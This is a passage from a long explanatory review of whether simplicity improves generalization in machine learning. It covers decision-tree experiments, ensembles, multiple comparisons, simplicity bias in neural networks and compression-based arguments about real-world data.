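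Average error rose steadily as the trees grew from seven tests to sixteen, as one would expect from Occam's razor. But among smaller trees, those with five tests were more accurate on average than those with four, and those with seven were more accurate than those with six. Discarding the unrepresentative training sets didn't remove the effect. When the experimenters trained on 31 of the 32 inputs, any tree with fewer than eight tests that fit all 31 had to be wrong about the last, because no tree that small can be right about all 32.

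For two simpler targets, "A" and "A and B", the smallest trees were the most accurate. On real data, error rose steadily with tree size for a data set about landing the space shuttle, but the smallest trees weren't always the best for one about fitting contact lenses.

In another 1,000 trials with the main target, Murphy and Pazzani compared pairs of fitting trees of different sizes, and the smaller tree was more often the more accurate. Choosing the smallest fitting tree also beat choosing one that was any fixed number of tests larger, and they did not conclude that people should prefer larger trees. The best choice depended on the size of the smallest tree. When the smallest tree had six tests, a randomly chosen tree with eight was more accurate with probability 0.56 and equally accurate with probability 0.21. When the smallest had five, no larger size did better, so giving the learner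 the correct tree's size, eight tests, would have made its predictions worse.

A general preference for complexity would have failed because so many complex trees fit the training data. On average, about 377 trees with eight tests fit the data, and 18 of them were correct. With thirteen tests, about 5,069 fit and 67 were correct. To learn a complex target reliably, a learner needs a reason to favour particular complex hypotheses. Murphy and Pazzani still recommended simpler hypotheses when the learner has no such reason, but they suggested that Occam's razor may be a "philosophical statement about the distribution of concepts one is likely to encounter".

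Murphy tested this idea the following year, and the results Webb reports match the prediction of the conditional reading. A bias towards simplicity did well when a simple classifier best described the target, and a bias towards complexity did well when a complex one did.

### Rules with a single test

The best-known result on the other side is in Holte's *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (1993). His program, 1R, makes one rule for each attribute and keeps the rule with the fewest training errors. He compared it with C4, a 1990 version of Quinlan's program, on sixteen data sets, most of them from the same repository that Webb used.

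Across the sixteen data sets, 1R was on average 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4. Two data sets account for much of the gap. On one about chess endgames, 1R got 67.6 per cent right and C4 got 99.2, and on one about soybean diseases the figures were 81.0 and 97.5. Almost all the attributes in these two data sets have few possible values, which limits how finely a single attribute can divide the cases. On the other fourteen, 1R was an average of 3.1 points behind. It classified 98.4 per cent of mushrooms correctly as edible or poisonous, compared with 100 per cent for C4.

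This is good evidence that very simple rules can predict well, but under the accuracy version of the razor they should predict better, and 1R didn't beat C4 on a single data set. *In Defense of C4.5* (Elomaa, 1994) replied to Holte that even the small gap was significant. Holte also calculated that if 1R had always chosen the best of its rules with hindsight, it would still have been 2.1 points behind C4 on average, nearly all of that because of the chess endgames.

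Holte looked for the explanation in the data. He thought that C4 was not missing chances to use more complexity, and that one attribute might account for most of the predictive accuracy possible on these data sets. If so, experiments on them can reveal only small differences between learners, which may be one reason Webb's gains were so small.

### Many trees voting

By the late 1990s, methods that combine many trees posed a more serious challenge to the razor. Bagging draws many training sets at random from the original one, grows a tree on each, and takes a majority vote. Boosting grows trees one after another, gives extra weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong, and takes a weighted vote. Fifty trees of similar size have about fifty times as many nodes as one, yet the combination usually predicts better. Domingos (2000) said in *Beyond Occam's Razor* that methods that deliberately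 produce more complex models outperform the razor in most cases. In *Decision Forests with Oblique Decision Trees*, even Tan and Dowe (2006), who favour short descriptions, call the gains in accuracy from combining trees impressive.

A vote can help because different trees make different mistakes. If three trees are each wrong 30 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 22 per cent of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216). Real trees grown from overlapping data tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller. Webb's extra branches seem to work in much the same way. In a later analysis, he found that, like bagging, they mainly reduced variance, the part of the error that comes from chance differences between training samples.

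A single pruned tree and a vote of unpruned trees don't usually have the same training error, so a defender of the razor could discount comparisons between them. That objection is harder to make against boosting, because in 1997 Robert Schapire and colleagues reported that adding trees could keep lowering the error on new cases after the training error had reached zero. In those cases, the larger of two hypotheses with equal training error predicted better, contrary to the accuracy version of the razor.

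### How many hypotheses the learner tried

If complexity doesn't cause overfitting, overfitting needs another explanation. Domingos proposed that it comes from the number of hypotheses a learner tries, regardless of how complex the chosen hypothesis is.

Suppose coin flips decide the labels of 20 training cases. A rule chosen in advance has about a 2 per cent chance of getting at least 15 right. If a learner tries 100 unrelated rules, the chance that at least one does so is about 88 per cent. The best rule then appears to be at least 75 per cent accurate, but it will be right only half the time on new cases. This calculation does not depend on the length of the rules.

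David Jensen and Paul Cohen studied this problem under the name "multiple comparisons". The training score of a single rule, chosen in advance, is an unbiased estimate of its true accuracy. The highest of many scores is biased upwards, and the bias grows with the number of candidates. The same effect can make a tree-building program choose the wrong attribute, since an attribute with many possible thresholds has more chances to score well by luck. The remedies are to score the winner on fresh data, use cross-validation, or correct for the number of candidates.

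Quinlan and Mike Cameron-Jones found a related effect in 1995, which they called oversearching. They varied how widely a rule-learning program searched among possible rules, and wider searches led to less accurate predictions on many real data sets. The number of rules the program could express can't explain this, because it stayed the same however widely the program searched.

On Domingos's account, poor generalization comes from trying many rules, and complexity appears to be the cause because learners that consider long rules usually try more of them. A later experiment with polynomial models on 30 public data sets supported his explanation, but the experimenters found it hard to separate the number of models tried from their complexity, which makes the result less clear.

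Domingos also turned the idea into a method that estimates a hypothesis's error from the steps of the search that found it. Two versions of the method significantly improved the accuracy of a rule learner. He notes the apparent paradox that the same hypothesis has a different expected error depending on how the learner found it. The rule's actual error doesn't change, but a rule that was proposed in advance and then fitted the data deserves more trust than one chosen as the best of a million.

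This resembles Pearl's point about the number of hypotheses, but the proof by counting bad rules doesn't apply directly, because it requires a list of rules fixed in advance. C4.5 examines only a small fraction of the possible trees, but the data determine which ones, so the number it examined can't simply replace N in the formula.

Domingos proposed preventing overfitting with domain constraints, drawn from what people already know about the problem, instead of a penalty on complexity. In the first lamp example, sixteen rules fitted the four recorded settings. If an electrician says that turning a switch on never turns this lamp off, that rules out fourteen of them, including "on when switches 2 and 3 differ". The two remaining rules are "copy switch 1" and "on when switch 1 and at least one other switch are on", which differ on only one setting. The constraint removed both short and long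 rules, but its reliability depends on the electrician's knowledge.

### Bits instead of nodes

Defenders of the razor have objected to how these experiments measured simplicity. In *Message Length as an Effective Ockham's Razor in Decision Tree Induction*, Needham and Dowe (2001) argue that experimenters should have used message length, a two-part total in bits, as in minimum description length. They report empirical support for the razor when simplicity is measured this way.

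Node count and message length can rank trees differently. *Decision Trees / Classification Trees*, a teaching page from Monash University, gives an example with three attributes. Naming the attribute for the top test takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The next test down takes 1 bit because only two attributes remain, and the one below that takes none. A node count treats all three tests as equal. Message length also includes the bits needed to encode the labels, so a larger tree can have a shorter message if its leaves are nearly pure. Dowe (2010) says that minimizing message length typically chooses less complex models than rival methods and also appears to predict better.

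This is a reasonable objection to experiments that only count nodes, but it doesn't explain Webb's result. His new leaves contain no training cases, so encoding the labels takes as many bits as before, and encoding the tree takes more. Choosing the tree with the shortest message would therefore have meant keeping the original every time, though it was usually less accurate. Webb made this point himself, and said that it casts doubt on the default priors behind such methods. Under a different prior, one that favours giving similar cases the same class, the larger tree might have the shorter message, but the improvement would then come from the similarity assumption built into the prior.

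### Searching harder for small trees

In *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper*, Esmeir and Markovitch (2007) thought that earlier experiments were too limited to settle the debate. Murphy and Pazzani could enumerate trees only for very small problems. Esmeir and Markovitch instead sampled from all the trees that fit the training data in many real-world domains, and found that smaller trees were likely to be more accurate. The correlation was statistically significant in most domains.

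They also built a learner on this idea, described in *Anytime Learning of Decision Trees* (2007). For each candidate test, it samples trees that begin with that test to estimate how small the rest of the tree could be, then picks the test with the smallest estimate. On several hard target functions, it produced significantly better trees when it had more time. Bessiere, Hebrard and O'Sullivan searched directly for trees with the fewest nodes in *Minimising Decision Tree Size as Combinatorial Optimisation* (2009). Their trees were competitive on well-known benchmarks and often the most accurate.

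These results are compatible with Webb's. A correlation across all trees that fit the data describes the effect of choosing a larger tree without a particular reason, and most larger trees contain branches the data don't support. Webb's trees are a tiny, carefully selected group of the larger ones. If size itself lowered accuracy, his additions should have lowered it too.

The success of these searches can be reconciled with Quinlan and Cameron-Jones's finding that more searching made predictions worse. Searching for a better fit gives more hypotheses a chance to fit by luck, but a learner that searches for the smallest tree that fits can end up with a tree from a much shorter list, since few trees are that small. The counting argument applies to that list however long the search took, so a thorough search for small trees could be safe on Domingos's own explanation.

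### Larger trees and smoother borders

A larger tree can also express a function that is simpler in another sense. Suppose A and B are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a case is positive when A + B is less than 1, so a diagonal line separates the classes. A tree with the single test "is A below ½?" misclassifies a quarter of the cases. Adding the test "is B above ¾?" where A is below ½, and "is B below ¼?" where it isn't, reduces the error to an eighth. The tree now has seven nodes instead of three, and its border is a staircase that follows the diagonal more closely.

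The target looks complex here only because each test can use one attribute. Tan and Dowe's "oblique" trees can test combinations of attributes. Such trees tend to be shallow and could represent this target with a single test. A defender of the razor can therefore say that bagging and Webb's extra branches sometimes bring a tree closer to a simple function, although they add nodes. This is plausible, but it departs from the measure of simplicity that most tree-builders used. It also holds only if the real border is smooth. On a parity rule, where changing any one attribute changes the class, treating neighbouring cases alike would make the predictions worse.

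## When does a neural network's preference for simple functions help, and when does it hurt?

Researchers could measure a decision tree's simplicity by counting its nodes. Counting parts doesn't work for a neural network, because a network of a given design has the same number of parts whatever function it computes. The parts are units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and an adjustable offset, and passes the total through a fixed curve called an activation function. Training usually means gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights and offsets slightly to reduce the error on the training data. A network that copies one switch and a network that computes a highly irregular function may differ only in their weights and offsets. Researchers therefore measure the complexity of the function, meaning the full list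 of the network's answers to every possible input.

### What random weights compute

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured the preference before any training. They gave a network random weights, ran every possible input through it, and recorded its outputs as a string of 0s and 1s. They repeated this many times, then compared how often each string appeared with how complex it was.

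The network had seven on-off inputs, two layers of 40 units and one on-off output. It could compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions (about 3 × 10³⁸). Some functions came up repeatedly among ten billion random networks, which would almost certainly not happen if all functions were equally likely. The frequencies fitted a formula in which the nth most common function has a probability of about 1/(89n), so about one random network in 89 computes the most common function. The common functions all had low complexity by the Lempel–Ziv measure. More common functions also tended to be simpler by other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical expression for the function.

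The set-up resembles Solomonoff's, with random weights in place of random programs. Its theoretical basis is a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for procedures that turn random inputs into outputs. If the procedure is fairly simple, the probability of an output is at most 2^(−aK + b), where K estimates the output's Kolmogorov complexity and a and b depend on the procedure. Under this bound, complex outputs can't be common, so a function that comes up often must be simple. The bound doesn't prove that a network has any preference, since a network that produced every function equally often could satisfy it too.

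Experiments can test the causal claim by changing either the target function or the learner's preference. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the network on increasingly complex target functions, and its error on inputs outside the training set rose. This fits the idea that the preference helps only with simple targets. But any learner that was good at simple functions would show the same pattern, whatever made it good at them.

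### Changing the preference

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) changed the networks' preference for simple functions as well as the target in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, the published version of their seven-switch study. They used networks with ten layers of 40 units and the tanh activation function, which squeezes any total into the range from −1 to 1. Similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs when the weights are modest, but when the weights are large, a small difference between two inputs can push a unit from nearly −1 to nearly 1. Each further layer can magnify the difference. Physicists call this the chaotic regime.

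In an appendix to the preprint, Mingard and colleagues worked out that as a network's width, depth and spread of weights all grow without limit, its answers to different inputs become independent coin flips. Every function then has the same probability, as assumed in the no-free-lunch theorems. Real networks are far from that limit. In their experiments, the researchers set the standard deviation of the initial weights at values from 1, which gives a strong preference for simple functions, to 8, which gives a weaker one.

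The preprint measures a function's complexity by counting the distinct patterns that a Lempel–Ziv dictionary needs as it reads the function's 128 outputs from left to right. The score is the average of this count and the right-to-left count, multiplied by log₂ 128 = 7. A constant function scores 7, and the highest score in a hundred million random strings was 179. Any such string can be written out in 128 bits, so the measure overstates the complexity of the most complex functions, as the preprint acknowledges. This matters little for comparing simple targets with complex ones.

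Each network was trained on 64 of the 128 settings until it made no training errors, then tested on the other 64, with 1,000 random starts for each target. On simple targets, the networks with the strong preference made far fewer errors. Their advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both kinds did badly. The networks with the strong preference most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the others usually learned one more complex.

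These results match the conditional reading, which says that simplicity helps when the target is simple. They don't show that the preference does harm, but a typical complex target is close to a table filled in by coin flips, which no learner can predict, so a preference for simplicity can't make predictions worse there. The preference can do harm only where the target conflicts with it but is regular enough for a different learner to predict.

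Large initial weights seem to hurt generalization by making complex functions more common rather than by interfering with gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues checked this by predicting the results without training any networks. They multiplied the share of random networks at each level of complexity by the chance that a function at that level fits the training data. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, and they estimated ε from the functions closest to the target. The predictions agreed well with the results from trained networks for both weight settings. They also approximated infinitely wide networks by training only the last layer of a very wide one, and the results were similar.

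The experimenters also varied the size of the hypothesis class by discarding every function above a complexity limit. With 100 training examples, a learner that picked at random among the functions that fit did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and its error rose steadily as the limit increased, as the counting argument of learning theory predicts. The strongly biased network's error hardly changed, because it rarely learned the complex functions that a higher limit allowed. A large class hurts a learner with no preference among the hypotheses that fit, but a suitable preference can make most of the class irrelevant.

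The same pattern appeared on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Drawing the initial weights from a wider range and adding layers both weakened the preference for simple functions and raised the error. Randomizing a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels made the task more complex, and the strongly biased networks lost much of their advantage. There are too many functions on images to list, so here the experimenters estimated complexity from how often a small change to an image changes the network's answer.

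### Why a weaker preference can fail completely

Mingard and colleagues estimate that, even at the widest setting, the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the networks' preference for simplicity isn't strong enough to offset how quickly the number of functions grows with complexity.

Suppose, as an idealization, that there are 2^K functions of complexity K, for every K from 1 to 128, and that a network gives each of them a weight of 2^(−K). Every level of complexity then has a total weight of 1, and all the levels together have a weight of 128. A target of complexity 30 has a share of the total weight equal to 2⁻³⁰/128 = 2⁻³⁷. A function unrelated to the target fits 64 training labels with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, so the functions that fit by luck have a combined share of about 2⁻⁶⁴. The target therefore has about 2²⁷, or 134 million, times their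 combined weight.

If the weight falls only half as fast, as 2^(−K/2), a function of complexity 30 is still more than 500 trillion times as probable as one of complexity 128. But there are so many complex functions that together they have nearly all the weight. The target's share drops to about 2⁻⁸¹, and the functions that fit by luck outweigh it by about 110,000 to 1, so the network will almost certainly learn one of those instead.

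Random networks with the narrow weight setting came close to the first case, with roughly equal numbers at each level of complexity, while those with the wide setting mostly computed complex functions. Both kinds of network preferred simple functions, but only one generalized well, so a preference for simplicity isn't enough to explain generalization. The preference has to be strong enough for the target and the amount of data. In the idealized calculation, even the stronger preference would fail on a target of complexity 100, because 64 labels don't contain enough information to identify it.

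Mingard and colleagues could not make a network's preference for simple functions much stronger than usual. They suggest that a network with too strong a preference would have trouble finding complex functions when a task required them.

### Simple functions that networks seldom produce

The preprint includes a smaller experiment with five switches and 32 settings. When the settings are listed in binary order, the answers for two of the targets repeat a short pattern, 0011 for one and 1001 for the other. The first target is therefore "copy switch 4", and the second is "on when switches 4 and 5 agree". These are the same kinds of rule as the two candidates for the lamp's wiring, "copy switch 1" and "on when switches 2 and 3 differ", except that the second target swaps on and off.

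Both targets have low Lempel–Ziv complexity. The strongly biased network could learn the copying rule from 16 settings. The agreement rule never came up in a hundred million random networks, and the network did not predict it well after training on 16 settings. The agreement rule's rarity among random networks therefore predicted this result better than its low complexity did. This is only one function on a small panel, but it is the kind of case needed to separate the effect of simplicity from the effect of a match between the network's bias and the target.

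Parity is another example. A short program can compute it by counting the switches that are on and checking whether the number is odd, so it has low Kolmogorov complexity. But changing any single switch changes the answer, and random networks tend to compute functions that are much less sensitive to single changes. On the five-switch panel, this preference made the network's predictions of parity worse than guessing. Mingard and colleagues cite this as one of the compensating losses that the no-free-lunch theorems require.

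When trained on 100 of the 128 settings of seven switches, the network predicted both parity and the agreement rule well. The preprint suggests that the larger training set may be part of the reason. A network whose preference doesn't suit the target may therefore still be able to learn it, given more data.

### Where the preference comes from

Many researchers had credited gradient descent with steering networks towards simple solutions. Chiang and colleagues challenged this in *Loss landscapes are all you need* (2023). According to *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024), Chiang's group used methods without gradients, including sampling weights at random, to find networks that fit the training data. These networks generalized about as often as those trained by gradient descent. Teney and colleagues got the same result with a different measure of training error, but not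 when they replaced the ordinary network with one designed to have no preference between simple and complex functions.

So gradient descent isn't necessary, though it may still help. Mingard and colleagues mention in their preprint that changing the number of examples used in each step of gradient descent can alter accuracy by up to 5 per cent. They distinguish why networks generalize at all from how to make a good network better, and think that details of training matter mainly for the second question.

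*Neural Redshift* looks for the source of the preference in the network's design. The experimenters gave networks random weights and two numerical inputs, so they could plot each function as a greyscale picture. A simple function produces broad, smooth areas, and a complex one looks more like static. They measured complexity by how rapidly the function oscillates, the degree of polynomial needed to approximate it, and how well its outputs compress. The three measures were closely correlated.

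The complexity of the functions that random networks computed depended greatly on the activation function. Networks with ReLU, the most common one, nearly always computed simple functions, however many layers they had and however large their weights were. ReLU returns 0 for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged, so multiplying a single unit's weights and offset by the same positive number rescales its output without moving the point where it bends. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, more layers or larger weights made the functions much more complex.

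Other design choices also affected the preference for simple functions. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals within each layer, stopped larger weights from adding complexity. Residual connections, which let a signal skip past a layer's activation function, kept complexity low at any depth. Multiplying signals together raised complexity. Adding more units to each layer made no difference, although it increases the range of functions a network can represent. The same design choices changed the complexity of text from an untrained language model in mostly the same directions.

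These experiments change the preference, but they use random networks that haven't been trained on data, so they don't measure generalization by themselves. The network designed to have no preference provides some evidence about it. This network represents a function as a sum of waves and treats all frequencies alike, so its random functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it to fit data, but Teney and colleagues found it "practically useless" for predicting anything new.

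Teney and colleagues also tested whether networks reach simple solutions because they start from simple functions. Ramasinghe and colleagues had concluded that they do, after finding that networks whose initial functions oscillate rapidly also learn rapid oscillations better. Teney and colleagues started a simplicity-biased network from weights that computed a complex function, and training still didn't lead to a complex solution. They conclude that a network's design explains both the function it usually starts from and the solution it usually reaches.

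### Targets that change abruptly

Teney and colleagues used a task based on remainders to find targets on which the usual preference for simple functions does harm. Each input is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15. The label is 1 if dividing the sum of the list by M leaves a remainder of at most M/2. As the sum increases, the label switches back and forth, faster when M is smaller. They tried M = 10, 7 and 4.

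An ordinary ReLU network solved only the slowest version. On the others, it could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new cases. Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activation functions solved all three, provided the experimenters tuned a multiplier placed before each activation function to raise or lower the preferred complexity. In the Gaussian networks, the best multiplier increased with the speed of the target. This experiment combines both causal tests and shows the reversal missing from the main seven-switch results. But some networks failed whatever the multiplier, so the right level of complexity was not sufficient.

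"Complexity" here means how often the answer changes between neighbouring inputs. The three targets differ in this, but they have equally short programs, because dividing by 4 takes no longer to describe than dividing by 10. The ReLU network's preference for smooth functions was a poor match for the targets that change more often, but a learner that preferred short programs might have learned all three easily.

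Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, learned the activation function from data. They represented it as a curve of about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the current curve, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on data held back from the inner loop. Each round used new starting weights and a new split of the data, so the curve had to work for more than one network.

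One way to measure a trained network's complexity is to move in a straight line from one training example to another and add up the sizes of all the rises and falls in the output. The total is higher for a function that keeps jumping up and down than for one that changes steadily.

On four standard image datasets, the learned activation functions barely improved on ReLU. When the search began from ReLU, it ended at a curve very like GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that is already widely used. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers found activation functions suited to image classification by trial and error, because they developed so many of their methods on such tasks. Even for images, it may be too early to conclude that a preference for simple functions always helps. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) aims to distinguish the role of this preference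 in different types of image task.

Teney and colleagues got different results when they kept the same images but changed what the network had to output. In classification, the network gives a separate score to each of the ten categories. In the new version, it had to output the category's number directly, such as 3 or 8 for a handwritten digit. A 3 and an 8 can look alike, so a small change in the image can require a large jump in the output. All the networks did worse on this version, but the learned curves clearly beat ReLU. More complex functions were also more accurate, whereas accuracy and complexity had no clear relation in classification.

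Both versions used the same images and categories, so the photographs themselves didn't make a smooth function right or wrong. That depended on how the experimenters encoded the answer, much as the value of pruning had depended on Schaffer's choice of attributes. The two versions also measured training error differently, which could account for some of the difference between them. But that can't easily explain why the learned curves did better within the second version, where all the networks used the same measure.

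### Tables of data

Neural networks have often done worse than decision trees on tabular data, where each row is a case and each column records a different kind of fact. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux gave irregular targets as one reason in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (2022). In a table of electricity prices, for example, the target might change sharply between Friday and Saturday. Such a jump is hard to fit with a smooth function, but a tree can represent it with one test on the day of the week.

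Teney and colleagues tried their method on 16 classification data sets from that earlier work. Ordinary ReLU networks were generally less accurate than boosted trees, but networks with learned curves matched the trees. The best networks had a separate learned curve for each column and were sometimes more accurate than the trees.

A curve tailored to the data might help for reasons unrelated to complexity, so comparing accuracy with complexity on each data set gives better evidence. ReLU did quite well on data sets where simple functions were most accurate, and the learned curves gave larger improvements where complex functions were most accurate. A mismatch in complexity therefore seems to explain at least part of the networks' trouble with tables, though they don't have this trouble with every table.

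The separate curves for each column suggest that complexity is only part of the explanation. On the electricity data, they produced sharp borders parallel to the axes, like those of a decision tree. Each column in a table usually has its own meaning, such as a date or a price, so a border that depends on one column at a time is often a sensible guess. Two functions can have borders that run in different directions and still be equally complex, as measured by rises and falls. On a collection of photographed house numbers, Teney and colleagues also found that networks with ReLU and networks with learned curves differed in accuracy at the same level of complexity, so something else must have caused the difference.

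### Learning late

On arithmetic tasks, some networks fit the training data early but predict new cases badly until much later, when their accuracy suddenly rises, a pattern called grokking. Teney and colleagues thought the delay might come from a mismatch between the network's preference for simple functions and the function it had to learn. They tested this idea on tasks such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 27. The network reached high accuracy about ten times sooner with a learned activation function than with ReLU.

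The curves that worked best for this kind of addition looked like sine waves, which makes sense because remainders repeat in cycles. Their frequencies varied between versions of the task. A single curve learned from 22 arithmetic tasks together raised average accuracy across them from 19.9 per cent with ReLU to 61.5 per cent. Curves learned from single tasks averaged 54.0 per cent, so the improvement came from something the tasks had in common.

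The experiment supports the mismatch explanation, but that explanation doesn't account for all the results. ReLU networks that eventually generalized kept their high accuracy indefinitely, so their preference delayed the right answer but didn't prevent it. Some networks with learned curves reached the answer quickly and then got worse with further training, which one would not expect if a better match were all that mattered. Teney and colleagues have no explanation for this decline.

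### Two features that both predict the label

A network can also fail because its training data contain a simple clue that is missing from the data it sees later. Shah and colleagues argued in *The pitfalls of simplicity bias in neural networks* (2020) that networks can rely so heavily on the simplest predictive feature that they miss more complex ones. Other researchers call this shortcut learning.

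One standard test uses collages that join a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. During training, the digit and the photograph both indicate the correct label, so a network can learn to use either. The experimenters then replace one of the two with an image from a random category and check whether the network still gets the label right. When Teney and colleagues ran this test, a ReLU network relied entirely on the digits. When only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was no better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

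The first record of the three-switch lamp had the same ambiguity. "Copy switch 1" and "on when switches 2 and 3 differ" gave the same answers on all four recorded settings. If every future setting came from those four, a learner that chose the simpler rule would never make a mistake, however the electrician had wired the lamp. The choice of rule matters only for the other settings.

Shortcut learning is therefore a different kind of failure from the remainder tasks. The ReLU network on the faster remainder tasks did badly on new cases of the same kind as its training data. The network that relies on digits predicts new collages from the same source well, so it generalizes by the usual definition, but it fails when the source changes. More training collages of the same kind couldn't correct it, because they would fit both rules equally well. A preference for complexity wouldn't be a general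 cure either, because a network that relied on the photographs would fail whenever only the digits were informative.

Changing the network's preference changes which feature it uses. Teney and colleagues could shift a network towards the photographs or the digits by using an activation function learned for that purpose. *Neural Redshift* had reported a similar effect for digits beside a coloured band, where the colour was the simpler clue. As the preferred complexity increased, the networks relied less on the colour and more on the digit. Beyond a certain point, they became worse at recognizing the digit as well, so an intermediate level was best.

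But the activation function was only one cause. Even with the curve learned for photographs, the network was less accurate on them than one trained on photographs alone. Its reliance on each feature also varied during training. With enough training, it came to rely mainly on the simpler feature, so stopping early gave a different result with the same network and data.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes treating simple solutions to hard problems with suspicion. Engineers have struggled with machine vision for decades, so a trivial rule that seems to solve it probably relies on a superficial clue. One proposed safeguard is to train a deliberately limited network first, because its success would suggest that the data contain a shortcut. This reverses the usual advice to prefer the simplest rule that fits, but it applies only when we already know that the problem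 is hard. If the lamp really does copy switch 1, a limited network will succeed even though the data contain no shortcut.

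## Are real-world data simple, and why would they be?

Neural networks tend to predict well when the target function is simple in the way they prefer. Whether this explains their success in practice depends on whether real targets are simple in that way. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024) that real targets are overwhelmingly simple. They accept Wolpert's no free lunch theorem but think it has little to do with practice, because real data sets have low Kolmogorov complexity and neural networks prefer hypotheses with low Kolmogorov complexity. If they are right, a learner that can represent almost anything but prefers simple answers should do well in many unrelated fields.

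No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, but the length of any program that prints an object is an upper limit on that object's complexity. Goldblum and colleagues turned trained classifiers into short programs that print the labels of real data sets.

### A classifier as a compressed file

Suppose two people have the same photographs, and one wants to send the other the labels in as few bits as possible. She can send a classifier first. For each photograph, the classifier gives every possible label a probability, and a standard technique called arithmetic coding can then send the true label in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the classifier gave it. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing to send, and a confident mistake costs a lot. Adding the length of the classifier gives the inequality

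K(Y|X)/n ≤ CE/ln 2 + (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + c)/n.

K(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that prints the labels Y when given the inputs X, and n is the number of examples. CE, the cross-entropy, is the average of −ln p over the true labels, and dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits. K(p) is the length of the classifier's description. The term 2 log₂ K(p) accounts for the bits that mark where that description ends, and c is a constant that depends on the programming language.

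Suppose two labels are equally common, so sending each one directly takes 1 bit. If a classifier always gives its preferred label a probability of 0.9 and is right 90 per cent of the time, the first term is 0.469 bits. The table gives the whole right-hand side, except c, in bits per label.

| Length of the classifier | 10,000 labels | 1 million labels | 1 billion labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 bits | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
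| 20 million bits | 2,000 | 20.5 | 0.49 |

The longer classifier predicts just as well, but it saves no bits until there are tens of millions of labels. Neural networks usually have many weights, so Goldblum and colleagues had to shrink theirs. They let the weights vary only along a few hundred or a few thousand randomly chosen directions and then rounded the results. The code for rebuilding the network and decoding the labels took about 2.5 kilobytes, or 20,000 bits. Sending the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs directly takes about 166,000 bits.

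The method compressed the labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 categories), and most of the tabular data sets the researchers tried. They had first discarded rows from the tables until every class was equally common, since otherwise a program could save bits just because one label was more frequent.

### How little it takes to reject randomness

Fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs have length n − k or less, so at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all n-bit strings can be shortened by k bits. For k = 100, this is 2⁻⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, regardless of the string's length. If someone shortens a billion-bit file by 100 bits, including the decoding program, the file was almost certainly not produced by coin flips.

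Goldblum and colleagues ran this kind of test on raw data with bzip2, an ordinary compression program. A collection of Amazon reviews compressed to 393 megabytes, compared with 837 megabytes after they shuffled it randomly. For recorded speech, the figures were 8.4 and 9.7 gigabytes. The probability of compressing random data that far has more than a billion zeros after the decimal point. But these files contain inputs, and the no-free-lunch theorems allow inputs to have any distribution, so the compressed labels are more relevant evidence.

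The same counting leads to a new no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose someone picks n labels at random from C equally likely classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier then satisfies

CE ≥ ln C − (ln 2/n)(K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c).

Guessing uniformly among C classes gives a cross-entropy of ln C. When the labels are random, the total number of bits a classifier saves over guessing can't exceed the number of bits needed to describe the classifier, apart from some small terms. Goldblum and colleagues prove this by combining the compression inequality with the fact that random labels almost never have a short description, which a short classifier that predicted them well would provide. On a million random yes-or-no labels, a 2,000-bit classifier can save at most about 0.002 bits per label. AlexNet could fit random labels on CIFAR-10 because its weights have room to store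 them.

Wolpert's theorem concerns how well a classifier predicts unseen labels, while this one concerns how well it fits the labels it is given. It shows that compressible labels are necessary for learning, but not that they are sufficient.

Suppose a data set has 100,000 labels, 60,000 of them "yes", assigned to inputs at random. Compressing the labels by exploiting their unequal frequencies saves about 2,900 bits. The saving is still more than 2,000 bits after subtracting a hundred-byte decoding program, so we can reject the hypothesis that the labels are uniformly random with very high confidence. Yet the inputs carry no information about the labels, so no learner can do better than answering "yes" every time.

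Rejecting randomness therefore establishes only Giraud-Carrier and Provost's weak assumption that some targets are more likely than others. It doesn't establish which ones. A billion-bit string that can be shortened by 100 bits is very far from random in the statistical sense, but it is almost as complex as a string of that length can be.

### Image networks and tables

To test whether the match extends across fields, Goldblum and colleagues gave tabular data to convolutional networks designed for photographs. They turned each row of a table into a small picture, with one pixel for each feature and zeros in any leftover space. The tasks included predicting flight delays and clicks on advertisements. Convolutional networks are designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Neither is true of these pictures, but the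 networks still predicted well.

They also calculated how much error the theory allows. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

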